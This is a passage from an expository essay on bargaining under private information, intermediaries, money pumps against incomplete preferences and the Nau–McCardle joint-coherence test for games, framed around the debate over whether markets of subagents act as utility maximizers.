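- If the seller's value is in the bottom third and the buyer's is in the top third, the broker buys at 1/3 and sells at 2/3, keeping 1/3.
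- If the two values are in neighbouring thirds and the buyer's is higher, they trade at the boundary between the thirds, and the broker keeps nothing.
- If both values are in the same third, the traders report them exactly. When the buyer's is higher, the buyer pays the seller's reported value, the seller receives the buyer's, and the broker makes up the difference. Neither can influence their own price, so both are honest. This costs the broker 1/18 on average.

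Each of the nine combinations is equally likely, so the broker's average profit is (1/3 − 3/18)/9 = 1/54. The profit from the easy trades covers the payments that keep the subagents honest in the difficult ones.

The broker can pay traders less to be honest because his knowledge limits the lies they can tell. A buyer in the top third can no longer pose as one in the bottom third, so the broker doesn't have to pay the buyer not to. But his knowledge has to be precise enough. If he knew only which half of the range each value was in, he would lose at least 1/24 on average by arranging every beneficial trade.

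This broker is generous, since he arranges every beneficial trade. A broker who maximizes his own profit would turn some of them down. Zhang works out which trades such a broker would arrange, and integrating over the values gives these average results when the only alternative is no trade:

| What the broker knows | Total gain | Traders keep | Broker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
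| Which third each value is in | 0.127 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Both values exactly | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

From the first row to the second, the chance of a trade doubles from 1/8 to 1/4, and both the broker and the traders gain. A little knowledge makes the broker less afraid of overpaying, so he completes more trades, and the traders still have enough privacy to keep a share of the gains. In the third row, the traders lose that entire share.

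All three profit-seeking brokers leave the traders with less than the 0.141 they would get from their own second-best procedure. The generous broker takes 1/54 and leaves the traders a combined 0.148 or so, which means that he and the traders share the missed gain of 5/192. But a buyer whose value is just above 2/3 gets almost nothing on his terms and about 0.087 from the second-best procedure. If the traders had a working procedure, that buyer would refuse, and even this broker would have to change his terms.

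### Arriving after the bargaining has failed

Suppose the outsider knows nothing in advance but sees the managers' reports after the mediator has left the machine idle. If the reports are $80 and $100, he buys the machine for $80 and sells it for $100. If they are $0 and $20, he gets it for nothing, or at most a cent, and sells it for $20. The second-best procedure misses a beneficial sale one time in twelve, so he earns $20/12 = $1.67 a round on average.

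The outsider's profit is again the whole missed gain. As long as nobody expects him, his visit leaves no one worse off, because the managers have already reported and end up where the mediator left them.

If the managers do expect the outsider, a weak workshop manager earns more by claiming $80 than by reporting honestly. When he claims $80 and the laboratory reports $100, the mediator arranges a sale at $80 with probability 5/6, and the outsider buys the machine for $80 in the remaining cases. The machine therefore sells for $80 whenever the laboratory's manager is weak, which gives the workshop manager an expected ½ × $80 = $40. Honesty still brings him only $33.33, because an outsider who has seen a report of $0 pays next to nothing. The weak manager will therefore claim $80, and the second-best procedure will fail.

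The managers' new behaviour follows from comparing the two reports. Let *r* be the chance that the laboratory's manager reports $100. A weak workshop manager expects 50*r* + 16.67(1 − *r*) from honesty and 80*r* from lying, which are equal at *r* = 5/14. Since the laboratory's manager is weak half the time, this means that she lies with probability 2/7 when she is weak. In the symmetric equilibrium both weak managers do so:

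| | Managers keep | Outsider keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | $33.33 | $0 | $33.33 |
| Outsider after a failure, unexpected | $33.33 | $1.67 | $35.00 |
| Outsider after a failure, expected | $28.57 | $1.53 | $30.10 |

In two other equilibria, one weak manager always lies and the other never does. The managers then average $28.33 and the outsider $1.67. In every case, the managers lose roughly three times what the outsider earns, even though both accept every trade he makes.

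Even a small chance of a visit upsets the procedure. If the outsider turns up after a failure with probability *h*, a weak manager can expect $33.33 + $6.67*h* from lying and $33.33 from honesty. The second-best procedure leaves no margin to offset this gain, because it already completes as many sales as it can while keeping managers honest.

The managers could respond by choosing a stricter procedure. As before, let *q* be the chance that the mediator arranges a sale when exactly one manager is weak. A weak manager expects 25 + 10*q* from honesty and 40[*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*] from lying, so honesty requires

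$$q \;\leq\; \frac{25-40h}{30-40h}$$

as long as *h* is no greater than 5/8. If the outsider turns up half the time, *q* must fall from 5/6 to 1/2. The managers then average $30, and the outsider earns $2.50. If he turns up more than five times in eight, no value of *q* keeps them honest. So the firm can live with an occasional visitor, but it has to turn down more good deals on its own account to make up for the ones he will rescue.

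### An intermediary who cannot refuse a good deal

A well-meaning insider would cause the same trouble as the outsider who rescues failed sales for money. Eilat and Pauzner (2021), in *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, study a mediator who wants only to maximize the gains from trade. The mediator decides which messages each trader may send. The traders then choose a message or walk away, and the mediator decides whether they trade and at what price. He can't commit to a decision in advance, so he approves a trade whenever the messages suggest that the buyer, on average, values the object more than the seller does.

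If this mediator asked for exact values, he would have to approve every beneficial trade, which the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out. He therefore has to ask vaguer questions. Eilat and Pauzner prove that the best such mediator lets each trader choose from only a finite number of messages, even though the values vary continuously.

If the values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mediator should ask each side only whether its value is above or below 1/2. If the seller says below and the buyer says above, they trade at 1/2. If both say below, each value is 1/4 on average, so the mediator expects no gain from a trade and is willing to refuse it. He refuses even if the seller's value is 0.05 and the buyer's is 0.45, because he never learns the exact values.

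This is no better than announcing a price of 1/2 and letting the traders accept or reject it. They trade a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2 per trade, for an expected gain of 1/8. The second-best procedure achieves 9/64, so the mediator gets 89 percent of what he could get if he were able to refuse.

Uniform values are an unfavourable case. In another example from Eilat and Pauzner, with different distributions, a mediator with two messages for each trader achieves a gain of about 0.42, compared with 0.32 for the best single price. They show that the mediator never does worse than the best single price, but always falls short of the second-best when the distributions are well-behaved.

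A well-meaning mediator in the firm can avoid the problem in a similar way, by asking only the workshop's manager what the machine is worth. If the workshop reports $0, he moves the machine at a price of $20, which the laboratory will pay whatever its type. If the workshop reports $80, he leaves the machine where it is, since it is worth only $60 to the laboratory on average. The workshop's manager has no reason to lie. The average gain is $30, which is $3.33 less than the second-best because the mediator chooses not to learn the laboratory's value.

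This is awkward for the stronger standard of efficiency, which requires a system never to pass up a guaranteed gain. Consider a firm that takes every gain it can see and another that sometimes refuses. In any round where both know the facts, the first does at least as well. But the first firm's managers know how it will behave, so they tell it less, and over many rounds it ends up poorer. An outsider who waits for the second firm to pass up a gain would find real cases, yet the firm would still be wrong to change its ways. The stronger standard can accommodate this if it applies to whole procedures rather than to each decision, but then it gives no reason to expect the idle machines to disappear.

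One way a firm can make itself refuse is to keep the reports from the person who decides. In the uniform case, Eilat and Pauzner describe a device that collects the traders' bids and passes the mediator only "trade at this price" or "no trade". The mediator is then willing to follow the recommendation, and the second-best is available again. The same device would work in the firm. A mediator who hears only "no trade" should believe that both managers are strong with probability 3/4. Moving the machine would then lose $40 on average, because it would destroy $60 of value if both are strong and gain $20 otherwise.

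Secrecy gives less protection against an outsider who makes offers. The mediator decides for both managers at once, so if he doesn't know their types he risks moving the machine the wrong way. The outsider doesn't need to know their types, because he can offer to buy the machine at $80 and sell it at $100, and the trade happens only if both managers accept. If a weak workshop manager expects that offer after every failure, he will claim $80 just as he would if the outsider had read the reports. To prevent this, the firm must stop its managers from accepting such offers.

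The firm might forbid the managers to trade the machine once the mediator has ruled, and make them pay a large penalty to a third party if they do. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) points out a weakness in such clauses. Once a sale has failed and everyone can see that it was a good one, the third party gets nothing unless the managers break the rule, and they won't break it if they have to pay the full penalty. So the third party has an incentive to waive the penalty for a small fee, which here could be anything up to the $20 that the sale is worth. The third party then becomes the outsider who arrives after the bargaining has failed, and the managers will anticipate that too. The clause works only if the third party cannot be bribed or the failed sale cannot be revived, for example because someone has scrapped the machine or shipped it away.

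### What an answer gives away

A composite agent's procedure must also be durable in Holmstrom and Myerson's sense, which means that no proposed alternative can win a unanimous vote among members who already know their own types.

A group can unanimously reject an efficient rule. Efficiency means that no other incentive-compatible rule is better for every type, but only the types actually present vote, and they may all be ones that would gain from a change. Holmstrom and Myerson also prove that some efficient rules are durable. Relatedly, *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) shows that, under certain conditions, groups that renegotiate through a mediator have efficient decision processes that renegotiation will not overturn.

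Voters in this position have to consider what must be true for a proposal to pass. Suppose someone proposes to scrap the firm's second-best procedure and sell the machine for $35. A weak workshop manager should vote no, despite expecting only $33.33 from the procedure. The laboratory will agree to pay $35 only if the machine is worth $100 to it, and in that case the procedure would have sold it for $50. Similar reasoning rules out every other fixed price except $50, at which two weak managers would be trading anyway, so the second-best procedure is safe from this kind of proposal.

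The vote itself may reveal a manager's type. If votes are public, a laboratory manager who votes to pay $35 shows that the machine is worth $100 to her. The workshop's manager can then reject the proposal, return to the old procedure, claim $80 and expect $66.67. The failed proposal has cost the laboratory $33.33. An outsider who wanted to learn a manager's type could make such an offer with no intention of trading, then sell what he learned. The laboratory's manager can protect herself by refusing such offers even when she likes them. The firm can protect itself better by collecting the votes privately and announcing only whether both managers accepted. The workshop's manager then knows that his own refusal was enough to defeat the proposal, so he learns nothing about the laboratory from the result.

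Refusals can be just as revealing, which matters for the $1.67 limit on what an informed outsider can take. That limit assumes that a manager who turns down the outsider's contract falls back on the second-best procedure, and that the procedure still works as well as before. Cramton and Palfrey examine this assumption in general by treating the decision to join as a vote. If anyone votes no, the members play the game they would have played otherwise, but with beliefs about the objector that they have updated in light of the vote.

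Their main example is a cartel. Two firms each know their own production cost, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Under the proposed agreement, the firm with the lower cost produces the monopoly output and they share the revenue. If either objects, they compete. If an objection revealed nothing about a firm's cost, a firm should join whatever its cost. Even at the cost where joining helps least, it expects a profit of about 0.100 from the cartel and 0.093 from competition. But firms with low costs gain least from the cartel, so an objection suggests a low cost. The other firm then expects tough competition and cuts its output, which makes objecting more profitable. Cramton and Palfrey calculate that firms with costs below 0.444 would object and that the agreement would fail.

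What a refusal would reveal can also make consent easier to get. When the same two firms consider a small minimum on output, a firm with high costs would prefer to object if the other firm would infer nothing from it. But objecting would reveal its high costs and encourage the other firm to produce more, so it accepts. Whether an outsider gets consent more or less easily therefore depends on what others would infer from a refusal.

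In the firm with the machine, it makes a large difference. Suppose the outsider knows both types, and everyone takes a refusal as a sign of weakness. If the workshop's manager refuses, a weak laboratory manager will claim $20, so a weak workshop manager can expect only 5/6 × $20 = $16.67 from the old procedure. The same goes for the laboratory's manager. Each would then accept a contract that gives them $16.67 when weak and nothing when strong, and the outsider could keep much more:

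| If a manager refuses | A weak manager who refuses expects | Outsider can keep up to |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure works as before | $33.33 | $1.67 |
| The other manager infers weakness | $16.67 | $18.33 |
| There is no trade at all | $0 | $35.00 |

In the middle row, the managers still formally have their procedure, but they are afraid to use it. Together they get $16.67 less per round than they could have had without the outsider.

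Cramton and Palfrey would question the inference the managers fear. They argue that the types people suspect of refusing should be exactly those that would gain by refusing under that suspicion. Suppose the outsider's contract offers a weak manager $20, and managers report honestly whenever lying gains them nothing. If people took a refusal as a sign of weakness, a weak manager would get only $16.67 by refusing and would rather accept, so the suspicion would fall on a type with no reason to refuse. If they took it as a sign of strength, the other manager would still report honestly and a weak manager would get $33.33 by refusing, so weak managers would refuse too. The only consistent conclusion is that people can infer nothing about a manager's type from a refusal. The old procedure would then work as before, and the outsider's offer would be too low.

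This is reassuring only if the managers reason this way and trust each other to do so. Under less demanding theories of equilibrium, they can believe almost anything about a manager who unexpectedly refuses, including that he is weak. An outsider who can influence how the managers interpret a refusal may be able to take far more than the gains the firm was missing. For example, he might tell each manager that only a desperate colleague would turn down such a fair offer.

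## A market that refuses two trades which together would help everyone

Private information caused the losses in the firm with the idle machine. A composite agent can also pass up gains without private information, if each subagent can block a trade. Soares illustrated this with a market of two traders, Alice and Bob. Each wants more peppers and more mushrooms and does not care what the other has. Suppose a stranger offers in the morning to take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms. In the evening, another stranger offers to give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob.

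Alice vetoes the morning offer because she would lose a pepper and get nothing in return. Bob vetoes the evening offer because he would lose two mushrooms. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have what he started with. Alice could then have given Bob one of the peppers, leaving each of them a pepper better off.

Nobody can pump this market, for the same reason that nobody could pump the pizza committee. But it has passed up a gain of 2 peppers, which someone else can collect. A passer-by with one pepper could use it to buy the morning stranger's 2 mushrooms, then sell them to the evening stranger for 3 peppers. Alice and Bob would lose nothing and might never know. If the passer-by had no pepper, he could borrow one from Alice and return two, so that she gained one pepper and he kept one as an intermediary's profit.

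Alice can't do the same herself, because the strangers' offers specify who pays and who receives. Soares and Wentworth came to describe trades this way after disagreeing about markets that outsiders see only as a whole. The price alone doesn't always show whether such a market will accept a trade. Suppose Alice's utility is the square of her peppers times her mushrooms, and Bob's is his peppers times the square of his mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 60 peppers and 10 mushrooms, a mushroom trades for 3 peppers. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, the price is the same. If someone then offers the market 24 peppers for 5 mushrooms, Bob would accept, since his utility would rise from 12,000 to 12,150, but Alice would refuse, since hers would fall from 36,000 to 35,280.

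Soares saw nothing incoherent in this, because a market may value a pepper for Alice differently from a pepper for Bob. The market's response to the morning and evening offers is harder to defend, because it turns down a sure gain even when the offers specify who owns what.

### How vetoes leave gaps

Each outcome can be written as a pair of numbers, the change in Alice's peppers followed by the change in Bob's mushrooms. The market starts at (0, 0). The morning offer would take it to (−1, 2), and both offers together would take it to (2, 0). Under unanimity, the market prefers one outcome to another exactly when it is better for at least one trader and worse for neither. It therefore prefers (2, 0) to (0, 0), but has no preference between (−1, 2) and either of the other two.

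*Why Subagents?* generalizes this picture by giving each subagent its own axis. One outcome is preferred to another if it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of axes that reproduces them. This number, which is one for an ordinary utility maximizer, is also the size of the smallest committee that could have those preferences.

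To see why one axis isn't enough here, suppose the market valued each mushroom for Bob as much as *w* peppers for Alice. It would accept the morning offer if 2*w* were greater than 1 and the evening offer if 2*w* were less than 3. With any *w* between 1/2 and 3/2, it would accept both. With any other *w*, it would accept one of them, so no value of *w* would make it refuse both.

As with the pizza committee, this lack of preference is a preferential gap rather than indifference. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defines indifference between two options as liking each at least as much as the other. Someone who likes neither at least as much as the other has a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option usually shows whether someone is indifferent or has a gap. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will choose whichever one comes with an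 extra cent. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone choosing between a better-paid career as a lawyer and a more fulfilling one as a poet. If this person has a gap between the two, another dollar of salary need not make them prefer law.

The gap in the market is especially wide because Alice would refuse to give up her pepper whether the morning stranger offered Bob 3 mushrooms or 300, unless Bob shared the proceeds.

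### A money pump aimed at the gaps

An agent that trades across its gaps can lose money. Suppose it has an apple, *A*, and has a preferential gap between the apple and an orange, *B*. It also has a gap between the orange and *A*−, which is the apple with one cent less in its pocket. It prefers *A* to *A*−, of course. An exploiter makes two offers, which the agent knows about in advance:

1. The agent may exchange the apple for the orange. It does not prefer the apple, so it may accept.
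2. If it has accepted, it may exchange the orange and one cent for the apple. It does not prefer keeping the orange, so it may accept again.

The agent has its apple back and is a cent poorer, though it could have kept the apple for free.

Alice and Bob are safe from this as long as both must consent, but they wouldn't be if Bob alone decided in the mornings and Alice alone in the evenings. In the morning, Bob would accept the pepper-for-mushrooms offer at Alice's expense. In the evening, Alice would accept a stranger's offer of 1 pepper for 3 of Bob's mushrooms. Alice would then be back where she started, and Bob would have lost one mushroom to the outsiders.

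This pump may fail even on an agent willing to trade across its gaps, because the agent's preferences allow it to accept each offer but do not require it to. Gustafsson calls such pumps non-forcing and considers them "implausible as exploitation schemes", since the agent might stop after the first trade and leave the exploiter with an apple in place of an orange. An exploiter who values the two fruits equally loses nothing if that happens. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, it completes both trades a quarter of the time, so this exploiter earns an average of a quarter of a cent per attempt.

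The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a defence, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) summarizes. The agent never accepts an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up *A* for *B*, it will not take *A*−, so it keeps the orange and the exploiter gets nothing. This doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, because it never preferred *A*− to *B*.

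If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices, the policy won't force it to act against a preference even in a longer series of offers. Suppose the agent has turned down *A* and now has to choose between *B* and *C*. It prefers *B* to *C*, but the policy forbids *B* because the agent prefers *A* to *B*. By transitivity, it also prefers *A* to *C*. Both remaining options are therefore worse than *A*, and an agent that had foreseen this would have kept *A*. Without that foresight, even an agent with complete preferences can make a trade it will regret.

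An agent that avoids sure losses can still miss sure gains. Alice and Bob follow Thornley's policy by refusing both trades, but they miss out on the 2 peppers. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss voluntarily or passes up a sure gain. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers every plan available at the outset and discards any that is worse than another. He proves that agents with incomplete preferences can be both unexploitable and opportunistic by following this rule, even when chance decides which offers they receive.

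The rule gives a surprisingly weak answer for Alice and Bob:

| Plan | Alice's peppers | Bob's mushrooms | Allowed by Petersen's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 | No |
| Accept only the morning offer | −1 | +2 | Yes |
| Accept only the evening offer | +3 | −2 | Yes |
| Accept both offers | +2 | 0 | Yes |

The rule discards only the plan of refusing both, because accepting both is better. So a single agent with these preferences could take every sure gain without having a utility function. This undermines the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing utility. Wentworth and Lorell reached that conclusion by assuming that the agent accepts a trade only if it prefers the new option to what it has.

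But two of the allowed plans would each leave either Alice or Bob worse off than before. A single agent can choose one of them arbitrarily, while in a composite agent the trader who would lose can veto it. Petersen's rule shows that incomplete preferences need not waste anything, but it does not give selfish subagents a way to agree on a plan.

Petersen argues that an agent following such a rule doesn't gradually complete its preferences just by making choices. It might eventually turn down so many options that it seems to act like a utility maximizer, but he says this confuses what the agent picked with what it was permitted to pick. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, anyone watching can predict where it will end up, even though it had no preference for hay. Some gaps in the agent's preferences may effectively close if it later meets options it had never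 considered, but he proves a limit on how many.

### The case for completing preferences anyway

Gustafsson argues that rational agents cannot rely on Thornley's policy. His objection rests on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the exploiter offers the apple back for one cent, the agent can no longer keep the original apple for free, so that lost option gives it no reason to refuse.

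If this is right, the exploiter need not rely on the agent making two careless trades. In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the exploiter makes up to four offers to an agent that has an apple, and leaves once the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts, it has | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The apple, less 1 cent | It receives offer 2 |
| 2 | The apple, less 2 cents | It receives offer 3 |
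| 3 | An orange | It receives offer 4 |
| 4 | An orange, less 1 cent | It keeps the apple |

The agent has a gap between the apple and the orange that a cent or two does not close. Gustafsson assumes that it reasons backwards and takes precautions, meaning that it avoids a path that might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. At offer 4, it might keep the apple or pay a cent for the orange. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the orange less 1 cent, which is worse than the orange, or with the apple, which it does not prefer to the orange. So it would accept offer 3.

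The choice at offer 2 is then between the apple less 2 cents and the orange. The agent prefers neither, so it might choose either. Refusing offer 1 is therefore risky, because the agent might end up paying 2 cents for its apple, and it doesn't prefer the orange to the apple less 1 cent. So it pays the 1 cent at offer 1. The exploiter now profits with certainty, and he could demand a large sum by adding more rounds, provided that the agent's gaps persist as the payments grow.

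Thornley's policy would defeat this scheme too. An agent that has refused the orange at offer 3 will not pay a cent for it at offer 4, so it can safely go on refusing and keep its apple. Gustafsson accepts this, but he denies that refusing at offer 4 is rationally required because, in his view, the agent has no reason at that moment to honour its earlier choices. In replies to Thornley, he adds that a good memory does not help, since the question is why the agent should care about what it remembers. Avoiding the pump does not favour the policy in particular either, because an agent could also avoid it by completing its preferences.

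These replies matter for what rationality requires, but much less for whether an outsider can make money from the agent. If the agent sticks to Thornley's policy, the exploiter makes no money, whether or not a philosopher can justify the agent's last refusal. A habit of keeping what it has would protect the agent just as well. The coherence argument is meant to predict how capable agents will behave, so it is incomplete without some reason to think they will not adopt such habits.

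The philosophical case for completeness is also weaker than the case against cycles. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, many decision theorists accept incomplete preferences as long as some complete ranking agrees with all of them. Alice and Bob's market passes this test, since any *w* greater than zero gives such a ranking.

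Gustafsson's argument doesn't imply that the market is irrational for refusing the 2 peppers either. He considers an endless series of offers, each of which gives the agent more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, it could have gained more by accepting one more offer, so even an agent with ordinary preferences must forgo some sure benefit. Gustafsson concludes that money-pump arguments should count only exploitability as a sign of irrationality. Someone who thinks a market should take every sure gain could restrict this requirement to finite series of offers, such as the two that Alice and Bob received, but would then need a different defence of it.

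### Side payments and promises

In defence, Soares expects intelligent traders to find a way to benefit from both offers. Alice and Bob both want peppers, and both can see that accepting the two offers would bring in 2. They could, for example, accept both and have Alice hand one pepper to Bob. If the market's rules prevented such side payments, the traders would have a strong motive to get around them.

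He also argues that they could manage without side payments. Suppose a stranger will offer the market one of two trades, each with probability 1/2. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If each vetoes any trade that loses them money, they will get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept whichever trade comes, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50.

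The agreement has to hold even after one of them learns who will lose the dollar. An enforceable contract would ensure that. Soares thinks that sufficiently good reasoners would not need one, because they would choose the best overall policy and stick to it. Economists usually assume that people will break an unenforceable promise once keeping it is no longer in their interest.

Alice has good reason to want a promise before the morning offer. If she gives up a pepper first, Bob gets his 2 mushrooms and can still veto the evening trade. That trade would bring her 3 peppers, so he could demand nearly all of them for his consent. She would then end the day almost a pepper worse off than she began. If she foresees this, she will refuse the morning trade, even though neither trader has any private information.

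A contract is harder to write if the strangers do not come every day. Suppose the morning offer comes on 60 percent of days and the evening offer on 30 percent. If they accepted every offer, Alice would give up 0.6 peppers a day and receive 0.9, while Bob would gain 1.2 mushrooms and lose 0.6. With the frequencies reversed, Bob would lose more mushrooms than he gained. Wentworth and Lorell solve this kind of problem with randomization. With the original frequencies, Alice could promise to accept half of the morning offers, chosen by a coin toss, and Bob could promise to accept all the evening ones. Each trade would then happen on 30 percent of days. Alice would gain 0.6 peppers a day on average and Bob would break even. She could give him 0.3 peppers a day to divide the gain equally.

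This works only if the traders agree about how often the strangers will come. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if subagents have different beliefs, there may be no probabilities that they all find attractive, though bets or insurance might help. They also expect a contract would need to adapt as the subagents learn more.

The contract also lets an outsider profit at Alice's expense. Suppose someone who wants peppers learns of it and comes every morning, while nobody comes in the evening. Alice loses half a pepper a day on average. The outsider gets peppers for 2 mushrooms each, a price Alice would have vetoed without the contract. Bob receives the mushrooms, so the outsider has not pumped the market as a whole. Alice could regain most of the protection her veto gave her by keeping a count and refusing any morning offer that would put the morning trades more than, say, 5 peppers ahead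 of the evening ones. This would limit her loss to 5 peppers.

Wentworth accepted that capable traders would probably make such agreements, but said that many real systems do not. The pancreas and the thalamus, a brain region, both use ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, yet they do not make side payments to each other in it. Bacteria have something like an internal energy market, but it has no contracts either. Even traders in financial markets coordinate poorly. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. They still disagreed about which systems are better guides to intelligence, a question that matters most for AI.

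The argument over side payments ended in partial agreement. Clever subagents that can make deals and enforce them should collect the 2 peppers. An organ has no channel for making deals, and a market may have no way to enforce them. But all of this assumes that the subagents know what the trades are worth to each other.

### When the traders have secrets

Now suppose Alice and Bob each know only their own tastes. Accepting both offers still gives Alice 2 peppers and leaves Bob's stock unchanged. Alice gains however much she values a pepper, and Bob doesn't lose. If Alice also gives Bob a pepper, both gain. Neither has to report anything, so neither can benefit from lying.

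They might still argue about how to split the 2 peppers, and a stubborn trader could hold out too long. But both traders would accept a simple rule such as one pepper each, whatever their tastes, so private information about those tastes need not make the package fail.

Private information about the offers causes more trouble. If only Bob knows how likely the evening stranger is to come, he has a reason to exaggerate the chance, because Alice's acceptance in the morning brings him 2 mushrooms, which he keeps even if nobody comes in the evening. The traders can avoid this problem by waiting until both strangers have made their offers, if the morning stranger is willing to wait.

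If instead only the morning offer exists, Bob could compensate Alice for her pepper with money, but neither knows what the trade is worth to the other. Suppose the value of the pepper to Alice and the value of the 2 mushrooms to Bob are each equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1. Alice and Bob are then in the position of the seller and buyer in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, so some beneficial trades must fail.

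As before, the second-best rule is to trade only if the gain is large enough, here if the stranger's offer is worth at least 25 cents more to Bob than it costs Alice. Alice and Bob miss 7 out of every 16 beneficial trades, but these are the least valuable, so they lose only about 16 percent of the possible gain. Being smarter would not help them, and an outsider who knows only the odds could not profit by fixing the procedure.

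Suppose the pepper is worth 40 cents to Alice and the two mushrooms are worth 60 cents to Bob. The market refuses the trade in which Alice gives up the pepper and Bob gains the mushrooms. It would also refuse the reverse trade, because no payment could make both of them better off. Adding a few cents to either offer would not change this. From outside, the refusals look just like a preferential gap, and the traders cannot close it by bargaining once they know their own values.

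For trades like this, private information supports Wentworth's original claim that a market of utility maximizers need not become a utility maximizer. When values are private, bargaining breakdowns are a normal part of even the best procedure, whereas Wentworth and Lorell treated them as a residual possibility.

Private information does not support Wentworth's argument about the pair of offers he and Soares discussed, because accepting both requires no compensation. It also does not refute Soares's narrower claim that capable traders will not pass up sure gains that an observer can easily point out, because an observer would have to know both traders' values to point out the missed 20 cents.

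Soares's advice to agree in advance can work even for the morning offer alone if the traders, like the firm's managers, sign a binding contract before they know their own values, but the market's gap will remain if they wait until they know them.

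## Players who take bets from an observer

In Alice and Bob's market, nothing could happen unless both traders agreed. In many other groups, each member acts alone and the result depends on what all of them do, as when two firms set their prices on the same day. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) asked when the members of such a group let themselves be "used collectively as a money pump". The answer they gave does not depend on whether the members have missed a better outcome.

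### How the bets work

When a player picks one strategy over another, she must expect it to pay at least as well as the alternative, whatever she believes about the other players. She should then be willing to take a small side bet that pays her the difference between what her choice pays and what the alternative would have paid. If her choice pays $4 or $1, depending on what someone else does, and the alternative would have paid $2 either way, the bet wins her $2 or costs her $1.

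Nau and McCardle assume that players accept every bet of this kind, at any small stake, and that they value money in proportion to the amount. An outsider, called the observer, sets the stakes before play. She might give each player a sealed envelope for each of that player's strategies. After play, each player opens only the envelope for the strategy they chose, and the bets are settled.

The observer achieves arbitrage against an outcome if she can set stakes that never lose her money and that win her money if that outcome occurs. An outcome is jointly coherent if no stakes do this.

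A group can fail this test even if each member has a sensible reason for their choice. In one of Nau and McCardle's examples, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Top is the row player's best choice if she expects Right. The column player would choose Right if he expected Bottom, she would choose Bottom if she expected Left, and he would choose Left if he expected Top. So each of these four choices can be defended. But suppose the observer holds a bet against the middle option with any player who chooses an outer one. If they play Top and Left, the row player pays 5 and the column player receives 2, so the observer keeps 3. The observer also keeps 3 at the other corners, and 1 if only one player chooses an outer option. Only Middle and Centre, where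 the observer gets nothing, is jointly coherent.

The observer could not have been sure of a profit from betting with the row player alone, because the bet on Top pays that player 2 if the column player chooses Right. She profits because each player is betting on outguessing the other, and they can't both succeed.

However, no group is bound to lose, because Nau and McCardle prove that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one jointly coherent outcome. Each stake can be read as advice that a player should have switched from one strategy to another some fraction of the time. The player can keep shifting probability between strategies in those proportions until each strategy gains as much as it loses. The player's bets then cancel on average, whatever the other players do. If everyone randomizes in this way, the observer's average profit is zero, so no set of stakes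 can win her money in every outcome.

### Two prisoners

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by testifying. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each suspect does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates mutual defection.

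A prisoner who cooperates accepts a bet that swaps the payoffs of defecting for those of cooperating. It pays 3 − 5 = −2 if the other prisoner cooperates and 0 − 1 = −1 if the other defects. Suppose the observer sets a stake of 1 on this bet for each prisoner and leaves the defectors' bets alone, since those would cost her money:

| First prisoner, second prisoner | Payoffs before the bets | Observer collects | Payoffs after the bets |
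|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 4 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 1 | −1, 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 1 | 5, −1 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only jointly coherent outcome. The observer can make money from the two prisoners if they both cooperate, which they both prefer to mutual defection, but not if they both defect.

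After paying the observer, two cooperators still have 1 each, the same as if they had both defected, and at any smaller stake they would have more. They end up with less than if they had cooperated and refused the bets, but the risk of losing money to the observer would be a poor reason to defect.

The bets don't reveal the inefficiency because each one compares two of a prisoner's own strategies while holding the other prisoner's choice fixed. Any gain from the other's cooperation is on both sides of the comparison and cancels. *Coherent Cooperation* (Nau 2006) illustrates this with a "prisoner's non-dilemma". The game here becomes one if we subtract 3 from each prisoner's payoff whenever the other cooperates and add 2 whenever the other defects. Mutual defection then gives each prisoner 3, the best outcome for both, while mutual cooperation gives them nothing. The prisoners would accept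 the same bets in both games, so an observer who knew only those bets could not tell the games apart.

### Correlated equilibrium

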